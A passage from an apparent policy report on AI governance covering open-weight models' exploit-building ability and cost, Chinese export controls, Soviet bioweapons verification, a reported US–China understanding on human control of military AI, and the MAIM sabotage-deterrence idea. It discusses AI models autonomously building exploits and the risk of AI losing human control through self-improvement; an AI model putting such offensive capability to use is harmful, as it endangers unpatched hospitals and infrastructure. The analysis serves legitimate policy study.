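| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI is less confident in the seven-month figure because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. The simulated networks had no defenders. AISI warned that the lag might not hold after April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. GLM-5.3's results in August suggest that the lag did hold, at least for building exploits.

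The open models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but at that price a hacker can afford many failed attempts.

Anthropic used the time for Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Someone then has to write a patch, the software's maker has to distribute it, and every owner of the software has to install it.

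The last step, installing the correction, often takes longest. If half of the remaining unprotected machines install it every month, about 6% are still exposed after four months. If it takes four months for half to install it, 50% are still exposed at that point, and if it takes a year, 79% are. Web browsers are near the fast end because they usually update themselves. Hospital equipment and factory controllers can be much slower, because their owners can't easily switch them off or may need the manufacturer's approval to change them.

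Owners who are slow to install fixes may even be worse off for a while after a fix is published, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. According to Kumari, the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. At that cost, attackers can afford to exploit old flaws in obscure systems that were once hardly worth attacking. Early access helps defenders find new flaws first, but it does little for organisations that haven't installed the fixes already available.

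OpenAI has also restricted its strongest hacking tools. In December 2025 it promised graduated access for people working on security (TechRadar, *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*). When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, OpenAI limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match Astra between January and April 2027. That gives defenders time to repair much widely used software, but not to replace a country's old industrial equipment.

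American companies decide which defenders to trust, and they will naturally start with large institutions and the makers of important software. A regional savings bank benefits when its suppliers release fixes, but it may have nobody to check the programs it wrote itself.

### The case for publishing weights

That bank is part of the argument for open weights. Moonshot says that published models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. A defender with the weights can examine confidential code without sending it to another company, and can keep working if the supplier withdraws the model. Users of Mythos 5 lost access in June, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone.

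AISI warns about misuse but makes similar points about the benefits of open models. Organisations can adapt them to their own tasks, no provider can alter or withdraw them, and some safety research requires access to the weights. AISI's researchers depend on open models for some of their work on how models operate internally.

These benefits are substantial, and they go to many people who will never be on Anthropic's list of trusted partners. But attackers and defenders don't gain equally from the same model. An attacker needs one flaw that can still be exploited, while a defender has to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. When both sides have GLM-5.3, a well-staffed software company may well gain more than its attackers, but a hospital with two technicians probably won't.

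The Centre for Future Generations proposes a middle course where developers publish weights only as far as they have shown it is safe. This is reasonable for a single company, but it works as a general rule only if every capable developer takes part, since one company can publish what another has judged too dangerous. The think tank pointed this out in 2025, and it has since happened with GLM-5.3. That model was released online four months after Anthropic decided to give only defenders access to a model with about the same ability to build exploits.

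### China's draft export controls

Only a government could impose such a rule on every developer in a country, and China has begun to consider one. The week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, Beijing proposed export controls that would ban AI-driven technology for generating malware and mutating it (altering it, usually so that security software no longer recognises it), and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the draft, open for public comment, mentions the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

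The draft could matter a great deal, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Its effect depends on whether Beijing treats posting a file on a public website as an export, and whether it counts a general model as a vulnerability-discovery tool. A narrow reading would cover dedicated hacking programs such as ARTEX but not GLM-5.3. A broad one could end the publication of leading Chinese models, badly hurting companies that have won customers worldwide by giving their weights away. Under either reading, the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded would remain in circulation.

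American policy is looser on this point. The administration's August plan to review new models for dangerous abilities exempted open models, so an American company could in principle publish a model that a Chinese company would need permission to export.

The Chinese controls would not, however, protect China's rivals from China. An export rule governs only what leaves the country, so Chinese military units and intelligence services could go on using the same tools, perhaps with less foreign competition. Beijing has good reasons to keep such software away from criminals and foreign governments that might use it against Chinese networks. Other countries would also benefit, since fewer hackers could download a capable model for free.

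## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections

Limiting what a government does at home requires an agreement with its rivals. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-documented case of a great power secretly breaking such an agreement. The programme continued for about 17 years after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect, and Moscow admitted to it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

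### What the convention banned

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire such weapons. They may still keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, including vaccines and defensive research. A tank for growing bacteria may therefore be legal or illegal depending on how its owner intends to use the bacteria.

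The convention did not provide for inspections. EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972* notes that Cold War governments were reluctant to let foreign inspectors into military facilities. The United States probably also felt less need for inspections than it would have with nuclear weapons, because President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 on the grounds that the weapons were not militarily useful. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

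### Biopreparat

Around the time Nixon closed the American programme, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay to modernise it only if the army stood to benefit. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten drugs but give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas can't confirm the quotation, and he partly reconstructed his account of the decision, because the official records remain secret.

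Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was the civilian part of the programme. The government presented it as a medical organisation, and some of its work was medical. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*, it had about forty research and production sites, and its staff divided their efforts roughly equally between new weapons and cures or antidotes. On the weapons side, they tried to genetically engineer disease organisms to be more useful to the military. The whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. The same page gives a total of only 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes for the entire military and civilian network, fewer than its figure for Biopreparat alone, so the site counts are rough.

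The Soviet Union classified the programme more highly than its nuclear one because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were illegal. Even senior managers at Biopreparat did not know how the military planned to use their work.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave totals of 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

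The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. National technical means could show that something had gone badly wrong there, but not whether the work inside was legal.

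The Soviet explanation also had respectable defenders. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, distrusted its second-hand sources. In 1988 he called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) dismissed the evidence behind the American charges as "largely discredited". The US government had hurt its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators failed to substantiate.

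Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him lead a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax, and nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. He published his findings in November 1994, more than 15 years after the outbreak. Even then he thought the leak might have been small enough to come from permitted defensive research, while American specialists thought it must have been far larger.

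### The defector and the visits

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a former director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in late 1989 and described the programme's scale. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces Kremlin papers that show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all the earlier Soviet denials, and the ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors protested in May. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with talking points that still denied the Soviet Union had any biological weapons.

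American and British experts nevertheless visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, as the weapons inspector David Kelly recounts in a chapter of *Verification Yearbook 2002*. The two sides had spent so long negotiating the terms that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of important laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, had been on the Soviet side during the visits and later confirmed the deception.

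Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, privately told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. He repeated the admission publicly in May, saying, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that they could visit one another's non-military biological sites at short notice, with military sites to follow.

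The visits to military sites never took place. At the civilian sites, the visitors found signs of work since 1975 that was hard to explain as peaceful, including large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack, but no conclusive proof. Russia insisted on visits in return, and its inspectors went to two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The process lapsed in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered. Kelly still counts it as an achievement, since it confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said and led to the dismantling of some equipment.

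### The protocol that failed

Members of the convention had meanwhile begun negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to it. By 2001 they had a 218-page draft. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no amendment could save it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) estimates that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, which changed constantly. Mahley argued that inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating, and that the visits would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The talks ended on 18 August without even an agreed report, according to *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001).

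Mahley's sampling argument is strong for a small programme but weaker for one like Biopreparat. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. Over 17 years, they would have about a 3% chance of visiting a programme's only site, but about a 74% chance of visiting at least one site if the programme had 40. However, a cheating government would try to leave its worst sites off the list, and the 1991 visits show that inspectors can visit the right building and still be unable to prove anything. Intelligence, which Kelly considered essential, can improve the odds by helping inspectors decide where to go and what to ask.

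The convention now has 187 members but still has no inspectors. In 2022, members set up a working group in a renewed effort to address verification (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

### Why the violation lasted

Soviet officials could offer a peaceful explanation for any suspicious laboratory because the equipment was dual use, meaning that it could serve both peaceful and military purposes. For example, when the visitors in 1991 asked about milling machines in Leningrad, their hosts said the machines were used to grind salt.

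Many people in the Soviet programme also believed the Americans were cheating. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg that they had all attended KGB briefings where officers said the United States was still developing biological weapons. The United States had tried to be open. It destroyed its stocks in front of reporters, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial.

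Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. If so, the scientists were in something like the trust dilemma, where better information about the rival might have persuaded them to stop, but their superiors were not, since they had that information and carried on. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals win money for new weapons.

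Suspicion ran in both directions, and secrecy about defensive work encouraged it. Jenni Rissanen, in the same yearbook as Kelly, cites diplomats who said the United States had left some biodefence research out of its annual declarations under the convention.

The Soviet government also faced few consequences when others found out. President Bush already had Pasechnik's information when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta in December 1989, but didn't raise it. Germany's future was at stake, and Gorbachev was losing power at home. Bush's priorities were understandable, but Soviet officials learned that they could keep lying while relations with the West improved. Kelly makes a similar complaint about the mid-1990s, when biological weapons competed for attention with problems that Western governments thought they had a better chance of solving.

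### Treaties with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The method worked because a missile is big, must leave the factory through a gate, and is recognisable whatever its owner intends. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

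The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that states declare the type, quantity and location of their material, and the agency compares these declarations with its own measurements. Missing material should show up as a discrepancy between the two.

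This system failed in Iraq because it depended on what Iraq declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly found Iraq's declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited. After the war, the agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only to states that accept it.

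Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects another of a violation can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory, including at undeclared sites. No member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to cases where a great power protects the suspected violator. An unused right might still deter some violators, but after almost thirty years a government with powerful allies has little reason to fear it. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

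### Where AI fits

AI resembles each of these technologies in some respects.

| Technology | Peaceful uses | Large, recognisable sites | Easily copied product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, because organisms multiply |
| INF missiles | Few | Yes | No |
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes, to produce it | No |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, for many ingredients | Usually | No |
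| Advanced AI | Yes | Yes, to train the largest models; no, to adapt or run many others | Yes |

Mahley's objection is weaker for training the largest models, because that takes data centres, which are much easier to find than biological laboratories and far fewer in number. It applies fully to adapting existing models. The researchers who built ChatBIT from Llama did not need a site that a satellite could identify.

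Even after finding a data centre, inspectors would struggle to tell what it was being used for. The same chips can train a medical model one week and hacking software the next, and they look identical from the outside. This makes a data centre more like a Biopreparat institute than the factory at Votkinsk, where an inspector could recognise a missile. The rules would also go out of date faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. They also doubt that an inspectorate paying $80,000 to $130,000 a year could keep engineers who might earn at least $500,000 in industry.

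The nuclear comparison suits AI chips better than models. Inspectors can count chips against an inventory, as the IAEA does with uranium. If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the copy. Germs resemble weights in that a small sample can grow into a large supply. But someone has to carry the sample, while weights can be sent over a network.

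Biological weapons were also easier to give up than weaponised AI would be. The United States abandoned them voluntarily because it thought they had little military value, and the Soviet Union still cheated. Washington and Beijing both consider AI militarily important, so they will be more tempted to break any promise they make to each other about it.

An insider might expose a secret AI programme, as Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat, but rival states could wait a long time for one to come forward. The Soviet programme employed at least 25,000 people at its peak, yet Pasechnik, the first to defect, left 16 years after Biopreparat was founded.

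## The 2026 US–China understanding on human control of military AI

President Trump and President Xi Jinping reportedly agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Their understanding has no published text, unlike the treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. The claim that they agreed to this rests on a television interview with one American official, and the Chinese account of the meeting is much vaguer.

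### Two accounts of one meeting

The official was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had accompanied Trump to the meeting and spoke to CNBC the next day. He called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would cover an AI system that reroutes a supply truck.

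China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only what Xi had said. In its account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That sentence does not mention the military. The Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

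None of this contradicts Bessent, and he may well be right that Xi agreed to something like this, since Chinese diplomats have said for years that weapons should stay under human control. But he was describing what he considered a major achievement of the president's trip, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Reuters mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

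### From nuclear launch to military AI in general

The idea goes back to a narrower promise about nuclear weapons, which President Biden and Xi made in November 2024.

| Date | Source of the wording | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | White House readout | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Chinese readout | AI |
| November 2026 | Bessent on CNBC | "Any military decisions" by AI, or "major military actions" |
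| November 2026 | Xinhua | AI |

The 2024 promise required nothing new of the United States, which had already declared in 2022 that humans would make all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons, and had agreed with Britain and France to keep human control of launches. China accepted the deal four months after The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argued that China had little reason to want one in which America offered only what it had already promised. China probably didn't have to change anything either, because both countries' nuclear command systems still required a human decision in 2022, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2022).

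The promise is also fairly easy to keep, because a government gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war and would suffer terribly if the machine made a mistake. But it covers only the final decision. A president could keep sole authority to launch while an AI system selects which radar signals to report as an attack. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has noted that both countries show signs of bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems.

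In September 2026 the two governments turned to AI more broadly. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related security incidents. After the summit that followed, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to the American readout quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

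DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Xi had already called at the White House for the development of AI to remain "always under human control". Xinhua's line from Shenzhen therefore repeated what he had said before. Bessent is the only public source for the claim that Xi accepted a new rule for military decisions in November.

### "Major" and "involved"

Bessent's broadest version would be hard for either navy to obey. CNAS noted in 2022 that shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear command, did not require a human decision. A gun that has to stop an incoming missile may have only seconds to fire, so neither navy is likely to give up automatic firing on the basis of his CNBC remark. If the leaders agreed on anything specific, it was more likely the version limited to major actions.

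But nobody has defined "major". It could refer to the number of troops, the likely deaths or the importance of the target, and an action can be major by one measure and minor by another. Boarding a single cargo ship takes few people but might start a war. A cyberattack on a power grid needs no troops. Thousands of drone strikes may each look minor but together decide a campaign.

"Involved" is just as loose. A general who orders an offensive is involved in it, even if drones choose every target afterwards. Christopher Kirchhoff says Russia and Ukraine now allow drones to fire by themselves. Those drones could satisfy Bessent's last version of the rule, because a person launched the operation. So could the weapons in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon had refused to accept a ban on using Claude in weapons that fire without human approval. On this reading, that ban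 is much stricter than the limit the administration has promised Xi.

Requiring a person to approve each strike would be stricter, but that person may still have little control. The Diplomat cites Lavender, an Israeli system that identified targets in Gaza for human operators to approve, and argues that these operators retain some autonomy but not full control.

The difficulty is largely that careful review takes time. In an invented example, software proposes 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, 30 of them wrong, and one officer has to decide whether to approve each one. She has two minutes per target. If she catches one error in ten, 27 wrong targets get through. If she had 20 minutes per target and caught eight errors in ten, only six would get through, but the army would need ten officers instead of one, or would have to attack far fewer targets. Armies face a real choice between fast and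 careful review, and a human is "involved" either way.

An army at war will feel pressure to choose the faster arrangement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act before its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on AI's recommendations. Researchers in both countries have imagined combat becoming too fast for people to control. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021).

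The Shenzhen understanding is more tempting to break than the nuclear one because human approval takes time, and a state that requires it could lose ships or aircraft to a rival that doesn't. If both sides believe this, they are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the trust dilemma, and reassurance alone won't help much.

### The Chinese ship

An American mistake shows that the presence of humans can guarantee little. CNN reported on 18 September that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises CNN's account in detail.

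An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Service members were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

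CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The military did not comment, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* and many other articles repeat CNN's story, so they do not confirm it independently.

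If the story is right, no machine acted on its own. People asked the question and accepted the answer, and officers ordered the interception. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have complied with every version of the rule Bessent described, even though nobody had checked the claim about the cargo before the report went out. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and officials said no single set of guidelines governs how analysts use these tools.

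The episode is also evidence for human control, because people stopped the operation. They had time because aircraft and a boarding party take a while to reach a ship. An automated exchange of cyberattacks might leave them no time to intervene.

### Whether anyone could see a breach

Even a precise rule would be very hard to check. Suppose both countries promised that a drone would ask an officer before firing. A programmer could change its software so that it fires if no answer arrives, or never asks. A satellite could not detect the change. Inspectors with access to the software would learn more, but the owner could install another version after they left.

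A state could keep records of each approval and show them to its rival, but this would expose its operations, and the state could forge the records. In battle, an enemy might jam a drone's radio and see whether it still attacked, but an officer could have approved the target before take-off. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre (2023), identifies several features of AI that make its military use hard to control, and recommends steps governments could take now to improve the chances of later agreements.

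### What an unverified promise can do

Lonergan treats the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control, because they contain no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. It seems fair to judge Shenzhen by the same standard.

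Such a promise can force officials to settle what they mean, which they are far from having done. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that Chinese experts had begun to give "meaningful human control" a concrete meaning, while the American side did not use the term. Experts from the two countries have met unofficially since 2019 and have written two parallel glossaries of AI terms rather than a common one, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. In practice, the governments don't even use the same name for the technology. The White House announced in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Beijing continued to call it AI in its readout.

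The two governments may mean different things by "human control". Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Party as well as to international security. A Chinese official could therefore support human control mainly to keep AI obedient to the Party.

A promise can also give officials a reason to talk during a crisis, which would help if one side's defensive software accidentally attacked the other's network. But China may not answer a hotline call in time. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She expects Beijing to stay silent until its top leaders have settled on a response. That could take days, and the experts who want an AI hotline are worried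 about incidents that allow only minutes to respond.

A call might not have settled the matter of the Chinese ship either, because American officers who believed it was carrying nuclear components would have hesitated to warn the Chinese government and would probably have dismissed a denial.

Critics can hold a government to a public promise. Members of Congress and allies can ask the Pentagon how it keeps humans involved. This works better in Washington than in Beijing, and an agreed text would help in both. Without one, if a Chinese weapon sank a ship with no human decision, the United States could quote Bessent, and China could reply that Xi had spoken only of keeping AI under human control.

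None of this would let a commander know whether the other side had removed human control from its weapons. He would have to plan for the possibility that it had, so he would still be under pressure to automate his own.

### What experts want next

The most specific proposals came from the unofficial dialogue shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He wanted the two countries to share a definition of meaningful human control so that they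 could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

These proposals improve on Shenzhen because they name the targets. A government can often tell that somebody has attacked its nuclear command network, but it can't see whether a human approved the attack. So a promise never to attack such networks by any means would be easier to check than a promise never to let AI attack them alone. It would also be harder to obtain, since both militaries may want the option of attacking these networks in a war.

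Alexa Sun and Wes McGovern, writing in *The National Interest*, focus on the incident channel. According to Al Bayan, they want the governments to define terms such as "loss of control", list the incidents that require immediate notification, and include military officers and technical experts as well as diplomats. They would also extend human control to early-warning systems, which the 2024 promise did not cover. Liao recommends working through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. This requires no agreement with anyone, and the ship would be a good first scenario.

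Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals from the Brookings dialogue. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, because one department of its Foreign Ministry handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In the United States, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, which may help explain why the clearest description of a military agreement came from the Treasury. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Trump's position limits what those teams could do. After the September summit he said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."

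### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They were attending a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes the talks' collapse to Russian objections that remained after an all-night session.

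The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states at the General Assembly had supported a call for negotiations in October. Supporting that call committed states to little, however, and the opponents in Geneva included states that build and use these weapons.

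Voluntary declarations have not had much more support from the largest powers. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States and China declined.

Bessent's rule may leave out weapons that select and attack targets within an operation a human has started, which the Geneva talks would cover. But the Shenzhen understanding has a practical advantage because Russia can't veto it. Washington and Beijing could write down what they meant without anyone else's consent.

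## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

A state that can't check a rival's promises might instead threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. The best-known case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

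### What MAIM proposes

MAIM begins with a prediction that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start such a project.

States would escalate the sabotage in stages, beginning with espionage and moving to covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, and then to open cyberattacks. The next stages would be physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down before physical attacks begin.

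Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and build their own successors. They fear this could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, to build data centres far from cities and to avoid fortifying them too heavily. Governments would also learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbot services, eventually with the help of inspections.

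The strategy's other two parts are more conventional. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous actors, while competitiveness includes making more AI chips in the United States. Nonproliferation partly conflicts with MAIM, because a laboratory that protects its weights well against theft is also harder for a rival government to watch and sabotage.

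In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. It is both, but evidence that governments will probably attack each other's AI projects does not show that doing so is good policy.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

For the threat to work, each state has to see how its rival's project is progressing, and both have to know roughly what would provoke an attack. The attack must also do enough damage without starting a war worse than the danger it removes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of standoff could be the default, but argues that it would be stable only if each side could monitor and sabotage the other's project well enough.

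A simple inequality shows how these conditions interact. A state has reason to attack when

$$p \times L \times s > R$$

Here *p* is the chance that the rival's project will succeed, *L* is the loss the state expects if the project succeeds, *s* is the chance that sabotage will stop it, and *R* is the loss the state expects from retaliation. With invented values of *L* = 100, *s* = 0.5 and *R* = 20 for a missile strike, the strike is worthwhile only if *p* is above 40%.

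Suppose the project has a 20% chance of success, but analysts put it at 50%. They expect a strike to prevent a loss of 25 and cause a loss of 20, so their government attacks. On average, the strike prevents a loss of only 10. If the real chance is 60% and analysts put it at 30%, they expect a strike to prevent a loss of only 15, so the government holds back, although a strike would have prevented an average loss of 30. In both cases, an error of 30 percentage points leaves the state 10 worse off on average.

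Greater fear makes needless attacks more likely. Leaders who put their loss from defeat at 1,000 will attack a project with a 4% chance of success, although 96% of such projects would have failed anyway. The inequality also explains why a state would start with hacking. If a cyberattack has a one in ten chance of working and the expected loss from retaliation is 2, the attack is worthwhile once *p* passes 20%.

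MAIM offers much less protection against ordinary military AI. If a rival's new malware or targeting software could cause a loss of 10, neither the missile strike nor the cyberattack is worthwhile, even if the software is certain to work.

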